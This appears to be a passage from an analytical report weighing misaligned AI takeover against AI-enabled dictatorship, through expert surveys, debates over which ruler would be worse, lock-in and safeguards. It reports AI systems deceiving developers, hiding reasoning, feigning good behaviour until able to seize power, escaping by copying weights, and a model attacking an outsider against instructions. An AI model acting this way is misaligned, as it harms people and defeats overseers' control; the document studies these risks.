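This 25 percent is a forecast for 2040, while the 10 percent for an AI catastrophe is for 2100, so the two cannot be compared directly. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 should lie between the 1 percent for 2030 and the 5 percent for 2050. Two more authoritarian governments by 2040 therefore look at least five times as likely as a catastrophe by then.

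The two outcomes still differ greatly in severity. Nobody can undo 800 million deaths, but a country can recover from authoritarian rule, at least if AI has not made that rule permanent. Germany, Italy and Japan all had authoritarian governments in 1940 and are now on the list of democracies that might fall. The forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many of the new regimes would last.

The forecasts also treat causes differently. The institute counted only deaths directly caused by AI, but the forecast about democracies would include one that became authoritarian because of an economic crisis or an ordinary coup. Comparing the 25 percent with a forecast for slow progress would better show how much of the danger comes from AI.

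Even if the dates and causes matched, the questions would not measure the risks of misaligned takeover and power concentration well. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe by using AI to design a plague, without any misalignment. A takeover that left most people alive would not count as a catastrophe. The index might still classify the America of Hadshar's scenario, which holds elections, as a democracy.

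The survey is better evidence that rapid progress would make both dangers worse. The median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Forecasters explained that society and governments would have less time to adapt, although some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of the population. Those who predicted more authoritarian governments argued that rapid progress would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

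### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran a survey about the spread of AI rather than about disasters. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026. The council recruited people by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America. Most considered themselves very familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent said the same of the technical side of AI.

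Respondents moved a slider between two or three and dozens to show how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six percent chose the side with fewer actors and 54 percent the side with more, and only 10 percent were near the middle. Brandt and Segal think respondents may have split because they disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring ever more computing power, which few can afford.

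The small majority for wider access partly reflects the respondents' age. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or older, the largest age group, expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49.

This question matters for coups because exclusive access to the best AI would help a plotter. But even if only two or three developers had such AI, they could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, and they might all be in democracies with working courts. The survey did not ask whether anyone would use concentrated AI to seize power. Wider access might make misaligned takeover more likely, because dozens of developers could then build a dangerous system by mistake.

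The respondents were more united in doubting that governments would cope. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal's summary of the results for the council, reports that more than 80 percent expect countries to have fragmented rules for AI, and only 5 percent expect courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep up. Three quarters think companies and other nonstate actors will gain leverage over governments. The respondents' main concerns included job losses, democratic decline and companies' influence over their regulators.

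They also worried that armed forces would lose control of autonomous weapons, which they thought would make war between great powers more likely. A simple malfunction could cause that loss of control, without any AI seeking power. The council's survey is therefore some evidence about whether the conditions for power concentration are likely to arise, but almost none about the odds of misaligned takeover.

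### Earlier surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This scenario ranked third by how much extreme concern respondents expressed, behind false information and the manipulation of public opinion.

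The scenario in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh. The one in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions ranked tenth, just after a scenario in which automation leaves most people economically powerless. In 2023, authoritarian control worried AI researchers more than either kind of misalignment did. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about something because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Someone could rank authoritarian control higher only because it was already happening.

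The survey also asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different random groups received three versions of the question, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version. It is unclear whether the question covers a permanent world dictatorship, which would not disenfranchise humanity as a species in Bales's sense.

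Small changes in wording may have affected these answers. When the question was about future AI advances in general, 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome. When it was specifically about people being unable to control AI, 51 percent did, although the outcome can't be more likely from that one cause than from AI advances as a whole. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference may be due to chance. A much larger effect appeared elsewhere in the survey, where respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2047 but every job only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same.

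The researchers also estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%. This suggests that many respondents doubted a central premise of the takeover argument, though they were predicting systems twenty years away.

Critics objected to the attention the extinction figures received. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI researchers also differ in how much they know about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning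 about the subject makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn about it.

An older survey, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, came closer to comparing scenarios of equal severity. In August 2020 they contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparable permanent loss for humanity, and estimated how likely each of several explanations was.

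Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world, and the other two were the slow and abrupt failures Christiano had described. The remaining options were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse of AI, and anything else. The median was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for anything else. When Clarke and his co-authors added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50 percent.

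A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI would probably have counted as misuse. These researchers therefore seem to have thought misaligned AI a more likely cause of existential catastrophe than dictatorship, the reverse of the order in the 2023 concern ratings. The survey shouldn't carry much weight today, because the detailed case for AI-enabled coups came years later, and people tend to give less probability to a scenario that nobody has spelled out for them. The researchers also disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one researcher, and the median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

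The choice of participants probably mattered as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, cites an earlier one from 2012 to 2014. In that earlier survey, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7 percent.

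### What a fair comparison would ask

In a fair survey, the same people would estimate the odds of both dangers, with the same deadline, the same assumptions about AI progress and equally bad outcomes. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that by 2050 most people will have lost all influence over how their societies are run, with no realistic way to regain it. They would then divide that probability according to who holds power instead: AI systems acting against human wishes, a small group of people, or a mixture of institutions that nobody really controls.

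Surveys would avoid double counting if they asked forecasters to divide a single probability between the two dangers. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 possible futures. Misaligned AI takes over directly in six, a dictator rules permanently with obedient AI in four, and a dictator seizes power but later loses it to his own AI in three. Asked separately whether each danger ever occurs, the forecaster would give 9 percent for takeover and 7 percent for dictatorship, which add up to 16 percent although only 13 futures are bad. A survey that divided a single probability would still need a rule for the three mixed futures. Takeover would be more likely, by 9 percent to 4, if the survey counted whoever holds power in 2050, but dictatorship would be more likely, by 7 percent to 6, if it counted whoever seized power first.

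The better rule depends on the survey's purpose. Someone deciding how to prevent the disaster may care most about what started it, because stopping the dictator would also have prevented his AI from taking over. Someone comparing how bad the outcomes are would want to know who ends up in charge. A careful survey could report the mixed cases separately and let readers choose which rule to apply.

The panel should include experts on coups and democratic decline as well as experts on AI, and everyone should rate both dangers. In the MIT study, experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The two groups could also correct each other's assumptions, since scholars of coups may underestimate what future AI could do and AI researchers may underestimate how hard it is to run a country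 whose people do not want to obey.

Even a well-designed survey couldn't easily test its forecasters' accuracy. Nobody could confirm in 2050 that a loss of influence was permanent, because a regime that looks unshakeable might fall ten years later. Forecasters could instead predict whether a regime would survive for a fixed period without any organised opposition, and separately estimate how likely it was to be permanent. The institute could score them on smaller events in the meantime, such as AI agents sabotaging their operators or governments using AI to cancel elections. But a good record on those events would be only indirect evidence that someone could predict a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover, since neither has happened before.

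## Which outcome would be worse and harder to reverse

Extinction is the only outcome that people could never reverse. It would not necessarily be the worst, since a cruel ruler with absolute power could make life worse than death. It is unclear whether people should fear a human ruler more than AI. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, lists three separate catastrophes: human extinction, the disempowerment of humanity by AI, and repressive, long-lived dictatorships that rely on AI. It counts disempowerment as a catastrophe only if the future turns out substantially worse than it would have been under human control, so an AI takeover that led to a better future would not qualify.

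### The moral judgements involved

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future human lives, while most people might survive under a dictator. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome if human survival matters most. People who care most about preventing suffering may disagree, because a sadistic dictator with a superintelligence could torture people for as long as he liked.

People who value self-government for its own sake will object to any permanent ruler, however kind. Others care mainly about how well people live and might accept rule by a wise AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

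How bad extinction would be also depends on whether AI systems matter morally. Much of value would survive if the AI that replaced humanity were conscious and lived well, but perhaps nothing of value would remain if it felt nothing. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, gives reasons for and against thinking that unaligned AI would be less likely than aligned AI to be conscious. Barnett suspects that people dismiss the value of unaligned AI because they picture a machine that turns everything into paperclips. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post by Paul Christiano on the same problem. Christiano thought that comparing future AI to the corporations people create was as accurate as comparing it to the children they raise, and an automated corporation that maximised profit across the galaxy might be worth very little.

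Human rule could also be very bad for AI. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. A dictator who kept billions of conscious AI systems as servants might cause more suffering among them than among his human subjects.

It is also not obvious that an AI should want what people want. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some people are sociopaths and sadists. An AI that faithfully served such a person could be worse than one with unintended goals.

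### Average AI and average people

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson of Forethought, is the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of ruler, an AI that takes over the world and a person or small group that uses AI to do so.

Davidson first compares AI with humans on average. He finds current AI models kinder, more honest and more patient than most people, and thinks their training explains why. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people learn during their lives that they can get away with some selfish behaviour. Developers reward AI for appearing kind and helpful, and can watch it far more closely than any society can watch its members. But Davidson admits that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AI for tricking them into thinking it has done good work.

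One participant in the discussion of the note collected experiments that compare AI models with people directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. But models differed a lot. In a game about giving to others, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up not cooperating at all. These models are now old, and it was easy for them to be generous because they would never spend the money.

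### Who would actually seize power

Even if AI is kinder than people on average, the AI that takes over may not be average. Davidson therefore compares the AIs that would seize power with the people who would. He knows roughly how much human values vary, since most people like friendship, pleasure and games. He is much less certain about future AI, which might turn out better than nearly anyone or care about something people find worthless. That wider range matters if only those with bad values seize power.

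Davidson shows this with a graph, but some illustrative numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a score measures how good someone's values are by human standards. AI scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while human scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a normal distribution, and only those who score below −1 seize power. The average score of those who do is:

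average = μ − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (−1 − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of it below a given point. For both groups a is −1, so about 16 percent seize power and φ/Φ is about 1.53. The average among those that seize power is about −2.1 for the AIs (1 − 2 × 1.53) and −1.5 for the people (0 − 1 × 1.53). So the AIs that seize power are worse on average than the people who do, even though the AIs as a whole are better on average.

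This result depends heavily on how much human values vary. If they varied as much as AI values, with a standard deviation of 2, the average for people below −1 would be about −2.3, again worse than the AIs. Davidson thinks human values may have a long tail at the bottom, and that people who seize power would tend to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

### Breaking rules and having bad goals

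Davidson then corrects his own graph, saying that a strict cut-off by values is misleading because good goals can also be a reason to want power. Someone who wanted only to end poverty, by any means, might take over the world to do it. Whether they did would depend mostly on their respect for the law, property and other people's freedom.

An AI is corrigible if it is willing to accept correction. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals, because corrigibility may be hard to train for reasons that don't apply to goals.

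To include this correction in the example, suppose that the 16 percent of each group with the least respect for rules seize power, and that r is the correlation between having bad values and disregarding rules. The average score of those who seize power is then about μ − 1.53 × r × σ.

| Correlation between bad values and disregard for rules | AIs that seize power | People who seize power |
|---|---|---|
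| 0 (unrelated) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 (the same thing) | −2.1 | −1.5 |

With these numbers, AI rulers are better on average if the correlation is below about 0.66. The correlation could also be weaker for AI than for people. A person willing to betray everyone around him for power is probably unkind in other ways, whereas developers might teach an AI kindness but still fail to teach it to obey.

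Davidson gives further reasons to prefer the AI. He expects it to have goals that people would recognise and mostly approve of, because people and AI seem to divide the world into similar concepts. He thinks human rulers are more likely to be vengeful or sadistic. An AI would need to be very intelligent to take over, so he expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes, although a person who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. In the human ruler's favour, he notes that people often do terrible things to gain or keep power and might behave better once their power was secure.

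Davidson's main doubt is whether future AI will resemble today's. Developers are running out of internet text, and he expects them to train agents largely on automated tasks such as programming, games and AI research. A computer would score the results without checking whether the AI was kind or honest. The agents could acquire drives to make progress every minute, use resources well and avoid anything the task does not require. An AI with such drives might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth little to anyone. Davidson suggests training programming agents in simulated companies instead. There they would deal with colleagues and customers, and developers would sometimes check their conduct.

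The July 2026 incident makes this doubt more serious, because Mythos 5 showed no sign of cruelty but put its task ahead of the person in its way.

Davidson nevertheless leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. His argument about selection is useful, but his conclusion depends on what AIs are like on average, which nobody can measure yet.

### Objections on LessWrong

Several LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed that average. The user evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because difficult alignment would make a takeover more likely and the AI's goals worse. He expected training that rewards results to make alignment harder. Someone else replied that developers could still largely control an AI's values by choosing what to train it on.

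One commenter shared MIRI's worry that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could take over, so training would reward good and bad goals alike. In the example, this means the AI mean may be far below 0, and selection would hardly matter because most AIs would have terrible goals to begin with. In a similar dispute over whether Claude is kind or merely plays a kind character, one participant saw no practical difference if it never drops the role. Others replied that controlling the world would be so unlike its training that its past conduct might be a poor guide to how it would act.

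Critics also argued that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, since hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. One participant doubted that history supports this, because every conqueror so far has needed other people. Even Hitler needed an inner circle, an army and workers. If he could have replaced everyone with AI that he preferred to them, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity and the survivors might have had no power. A ruler who didn't care about people, even without wanting them dead, could therefore be as dangerous as an AI that didn't care about them.

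The critic replied that most human desires, apart from physical needs, involve other people. A tyrant wants people to love him, fear him or admit he was right, the critic argued, and simulated people might not satisfy him. The other participant expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones, and to satisfy the tyrant. It seems likely that at least some rulers would want human subjects, but they might not want those subjects to be happy.

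Another commenter argued that a dictator would care mainly about what happens near him, so life might be bad in his palace and mediocre on his planet but good in galaxies he never visits. Someone else objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to collect all the matter in those galaxies before anyone else could use it.

### Whether secure power would make a ruler kinder

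All this assumes that a ruler's character stays roughly the same. Seth Herd and the blogger cousin_it debated this assumption in a joint LessWrong post.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that competition for power makes people cruel, and that secure power would remove the reasons for cruelty. Kings risked torture and death if they lost the throne, they exploited people because they needed money, and their advisers lied to them. In his view, a ruler with a loyal, honest artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have none of these problems. He thinks Russian nobles, for example, mistreated their serfs mainly for money and seldom out of sadism, though he says he learned about them entirely by asking AI models. He also thinks incompetence caused many of the deaths under past dictators. One Soviet official promised to triple meat production and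 slaughtered so many animals that he ruined production for years.

Generosity would also take only a small share of a ruler's resources. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a ruler who gave away 1 percent of its output would be giving people ten times what the whole world produces today. Herd thinks most rulers would do this because most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. He also expects their values to improve over centuries of reflection. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent.

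Cousin_it thinks history shows the opposite. King Leopold II treated Belgians fairly well and the Congolese horribly, and cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power Leopold had over each. Herd could answer that Leopold wanted rubber, which a superintelligence could supply without forced labour. But the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it was not generous to them. A ruler with plenty to spare might spend it on creatures he liked better than people. He might also impose his religion on everyone, or choose an AI that flattered him and gradually come to see other people as less real.

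The replies raised other problems with Herd's view of human psychology. One commenter called his argument "wishful thinking", arguing that someone who seriously harms others for a small gain is already evil, even if he gets no pleasure from the harm. Herd answered that gain would no longer be a motive. Another commenter suggested that a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never faces a difficulty would probably not become wise, and that a comfortable adult might not either. A third observed that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might control what his subjects believe so that they keep admiring him.

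People can also be kind to their own group and cruel to everyone else. A commenter on *Alignment to evil*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argued that the balance between a ruler's empathy and sadism therefore matters less than whom he cares about. It might be especially hard to persuade him to care about people who hate him, as many of his subjects would. The post also cites a survey in which a tenth of respondents said they would create a hell of eternal suffering. Another commenter suspected that many of them were joking, since the share was about the same in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan.

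Herd is right that nobody has ever had power as secure as this ruler's would be, so history is an imperfect guide. The lack of precedent is also a reason to doubt Herd's figures, which he calls very uncertain. Before becoming secure, the ruler would have spent his life competing for power, and he might keep the habits that helped him win.

Even Herd's optimistic estimate leaves a 1 to 10 percent chance of a truly horrible outcome if the people most likely to gain control do so. Suppose the chance is 5 percent and the other 95 percent of outcomes are good. Anyone who thinks the horrible outcome is more than 19 times as bad as the good one is good would prefer extinction to this gamble. How much weight people give to suffering can therefore decide which outcome they rank as worse, even if nearly all rulers would be kind.

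### Why dictatorships have ended so far

A brutal regime that lasts 20 years is a much smaller disaster than one that lasts a million. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023; first written in 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine what has ended past regimes and whether AI could keep the same things from ending future ones. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but they don't assume superintelligence.

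Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost the war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime with AGI would still face these threats unless it dominated the world or belonged to a world government.

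Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers succession the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI systems need not age, and they might help develop medicine that keeps the ruler alive. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, so most would still lose power for other reasons.

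New technology can change what people believe or which groups are strongest. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear once people or AI had invented every major technology. It might disappear much sooner if a regime were so far ahead that no new invention could help its opponents catch up.

Finally, regimes have fallen to coups and revolutions that soldiers and officials joined or refused to stop. AI could remove this cause more directly than the others, by replacing those people. Open revolt would then be hopeless if the regime also had far more weapons than its subjects.

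### How a regime could preserve its values

Founders who want their values to outlast them have so far had to rely on followers and written texts. Nobody can ask the Bible's authors what they think of a moral problem created by new technology. A regime with AGI could store an AI mind that had learned its founder's views in detail, and perhaps eventually a digital copy of the founder's brain. It could ask this mind to judge new cases.

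Computers can make such records extremely durable by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at the same point, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03 percent. With 11 copies, it is less than one in a billion. One earthquake could destroy all the copies in a building, so the regime would also have to keep them in different parts of the world.

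Preserving an AI's goals while it learns is harder. An AI that governs has to learn about new people, inventions and arguments, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the regime could start fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions, describe the situation differently to each and follow the majority. It could also frequently reset its other systems to versions it had already tested, and have more reliable AI supervise them. If a philosophical question made the copies disagree, a cautious regime could ban the question. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy, technology and social change altogether.

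These methods could defeat Herd's hope that a ruler will become wiser. A system that protects the founder's original values would treat moral progress as a fault. Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to bind himself like this, because he would give up his freedom to change his mind. But the ruler could lock in his values gradually, first securing a few decades of stability, then extending it as the technology improved and he grew more certain of his views.

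A regime could do all of this with human-level AI, so it would not have to solve the hardest version of the alignment problem. The AI would need only roughly the right values, and a regime without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to align it. Rogero's warning that a would-be ruler would lose control of a superintelligence therefore applies less to a ruler who stopped at human-level AI and prevented anyone else from going further.

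The argument is about what is feasible, not what people will choose to do. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could survive without growth or new technology. They also consider trillions of years plausible, unless the society meets an alien civilisation. They are least certain that anyone could align AGI and keep its values from drifting. They expect misaligned AI to end up ruling instead of humans if nobody solves alignment but companies keep building more capable AI.

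The methods that could keep a bad regime in power indefinitely could also protect democracy or basic rights, or enforce a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. An institution could also resist every change except those that come from democratic votes or moral reflection.

### Whether anyone could undo a takeover

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought most AI takeovers would be harder to recover from than all but the very worst human takeovers, because a human ruler can die or change his mind, and may value other people for their own sake. Someone replied that the ruler would ask his AI how to stay in power. The commenter conceded that the AI might make him immortal, but thought a ruler who still had a human brain would be easier to influence than a superintelligence.

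This is a good reason to prefer a human ruler in the early years, before he has solved succession or replaced all his soldiers. It becomes much weaker if he achieves the kind of lock-in Finnveden and his co-authors describe. A ruler could also lose power to his own AI, which would end the dictatorship without restoring anyone else's freedom.

An AI ruler might be removable too, if people had chosen it and kept the means to replace it. Another commenter imagined an AI "guardian" with a fixed term, after which people could elect a different model or end the arrangement. The commenter doubted that an AI would stay honest for long if it kept learning, but thought that power would not corrupt one that never changed. In a misaligned takeover, by contrast, the AI would have seized control against people's wishes and would have strong reasons to prevent an election.

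## Whether guarding against one danger increases the other

Some safeguards reduce the risk of both misaligned takeover and power concentration, mainly because they let more people find out what AI systems and their owners are doing. Others reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, an official with the authority to stop dangerous AI could abuse that authority, and spreading AI widely enough to prevent a monopoly gives more people the chance to make a disastrous mistake.

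### Safeguards that help against both

Auditors looking for hidden goals try to find out what a model would do if it thought nobody was checking. They can stage opportunities for it to misbehave, examine its internal workings, and search its training data for examples that reward the wrong behaviour. An accidental goal and a secret loyalty could look much the same in these tests. But whoever trains a secret loyalty into a model may leave evidence in training records or messages to colleagues. That person may also control what the auditors see, so auditors need access that the company's managers cannot restrict.

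Auditors also have to test whether a model would help its developer seize power. A model that does everything its developer wants would pass a test for misalignment, but it would also help the developer carry out a coup. Auditors could check for this by posing as the chief executive and asking the model to help deceive the board or rig an election.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or retrain it for another purpose. Good security makes it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself to outside computers, and for spies or employees to steal it. A company can also require several people to approve any change to the weights, so that nobody can secretly make the model loyal to a particular person or group. But security against outsiders does little to constrain a chief executive who controls access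 to the weights.

Transparency about capabilities gives everyone else time to prepare. In 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and Michigan proposed bills that would make major developers publish safety and security protocols. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, these protocols generally have to explain how a company assesses and reduces risks and protects its systems. Outside researchers could use them to point out weak tests for misalignment. The protocols would be less useful for detecting someone plotting to seize power, because outsiders would also need to know how capable the unreleased models are, who can use them and for what. Disclosure may also lead companies that learn they are behind to cut corners to catch up.

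Incident reports can cover both dangers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, the act would require developers to report stolen weights, models that deceive their developers, and any loss of control.

Employees may be the only people who can notice either danger early. They might see that a model is hiding its reasoning, or that an executive refuses to explain changes he wants made to it. In comments on California's AI policy for LawAI, a legal research institute, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold recommend protecting whistleblowers who disclose a risk to public safety even if nobody has broken a law or company policy. This protection is especially important for coups, because much of the preparation in Forethought's scenarios is legal.

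In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. One of them believed it was "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, Hashim and Irwin report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). One employee's account isn't enough to show why OpenAI fired them, but it could make others slower to raise concerns. There will also be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI takes over research. If AI did nearly all of a company's work, perhaps only a dozen people would know enough to expose a plot.

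### Company rules on seizing power

Companies can also train their models to refuse to help with a power grab. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. It forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. As in Forethought's account of coups, the model is meant to refuse as a soldier or an official might. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks would still apply, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

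OpenAI's rules are less specific about coups. Its 2018 Charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In December 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

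These rules work only if training makes the models follow them. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider even after researchers instructed it not to. A company could also change its rules, or build a version of the model without them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* similarly argues that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of its hacking ability may have been responsible, but that the public should not have to rely on "which CEO is in charge".

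If a model can refuse its developers, they may be unable to correct it when they need to. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a superintelligence that permanently protects democracy. It would have to resist any attempt to change that goal. If the developers had defined democracy badly, they could not fix the mistake, and people might never be able to adopt a better form of government.

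However, an AI can refuse an order without resisting correction. It could decline to help with a coup but still let its developers shut it down or retrain it. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach: Claude may object and refuse to take part, but may not deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee it. A plotter could still retrain the model until it stopped refusing, so this approach depends on the security rule that several people must approve changes to the weights.

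### One project or many

Writing for Forethought in December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson examined whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into a single project. A merger would end the race among Western companies, which could leave more time for safety. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. China might fall further behind, or it might see the project as a threat and speed up. The effect on security is also uncertain. A government could protect one project better than several, but the project would attract more determined spies.

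A merger's effect on the concentration of power is much clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor to check its models or offer the public an alternative, and whoever captured it would control the best AI in the West. Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a merger mainly for this reason.

Spreading AI widely could guard against dictatorship, but it increases the risk of misalignment and misuse. *By Strong Default* argues that it could prevent a dictatorship if many people controlled AI at every stage of development and each new generation was too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Both conditions would be hard to meet. The best models need supercomputers, and their developers have strong incentives to keep them to themselves. A fast takeoff could also make the newest model stronger than all its predecessors together. The essay concludes that distribution is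 probably not worth the added risks.

The risk that at least one developer loses control of a dangerous system can rise sharply with the number of developers. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the overall risk is about 6 percent with three developers and about 45 percent with 30. But a plotter would find it much harder to gain a monopoly if there were 30 developers rather than three, and the other 29 might be able to contain one developer's mistake.

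Whether wide access is safe depends largely on whether defenders with good AI can stop an attacker whose AI is equally good. If they can, most failures will be survivable, and it makes sense to worry more about a monopoly on AI. If a single escaped superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI believes, every additional developer is a serious danger.

A compromise would be to have a few developers under separate control and give auditors, courts and legislators access to their best models. This would prevent a president or a thief from gaining a monopoly by taking over one company, while leaving few enough companies for regulators to supervise. The companies might still collude, or a government might take over all of them in an emergency.

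### Strict controls and permanent rule

Controls meant to slow AI down could themselves be dangerous. Some propose limiting AI worldwide by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Whoever ran such a system would need extensive powers of inspection and enforcement, and would decide who could use one of the world's most valuable resources. A leader who was already weakening democratic institutions might use those powers to stay in office for good. If his rule caused enough suffering, the result could be worse than the extinction the controls were meant to prevent. People who want to slow AI down often leave out this danger by comparing a high risk of extinction only with a delay that hardly matters over the whole future of civilisation.

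Monitoring AI chips threatens privacy more than monitoring uranium, which supporters of chip controls sometimes cite as a reassuring precedent. Apart from weapons, uranium is mainly used to generate electricity, and inspectors can watch the power stations without watching what people do with the electricity. AI chips have a huge range of legitimate uses, and no known technical method detects only the dangerous ones while leaving everyone else's privacy intact. This argument is much weaker against milder measures, such as export controls or requiring companies that rent out chips to know who their customers are.

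*By Strong Default* gives a reason to think democracy is in greater danger without strict controls. In its example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats it. Congress demands that DARPA hand over control, and DARPA refuses. Democracy would survive only if the person in control allowed it to, whether the superintelligence came from a democracy or a dictatorship. The essay reaches this conclusion even for a system perfectly aligned with its owner. It offers some hope if progress is slow or if the AI itself protects democracy.

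A commenter on the essay thought a messy balance of power was more likely, because dozens of developers in rival countries are racing at once. Overwhelming military superiority did not let the United States create stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, and nuclear weapons did not lead to a world dictatorship. People inside DARPA could expose or sabotage the plot, and its data centres would depend on the rest of the country for energy and staff.

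These objections are convincing only while the plotter needs people, and a superintelligence with robots and its own power supply might eventually need none. The example also assumes that nobody else has a comparable system, which is much more likely after a fast takeoff than a slow one.

An agency that rations AI chips relies on inspectors, police and judges, who could refuse to enforce an illegal order, whereas someone who commands a superintelligence might not have to rely on anyone. Strict chip controls therefore seem the smaller threat to democracy if they prevent superintelligence and voters can still remove the people who run them. They would be a much greater threat if a government exempted its own laboratories, because it could then stop its rivals while building the most powerful AI itself.

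### What a pause would do

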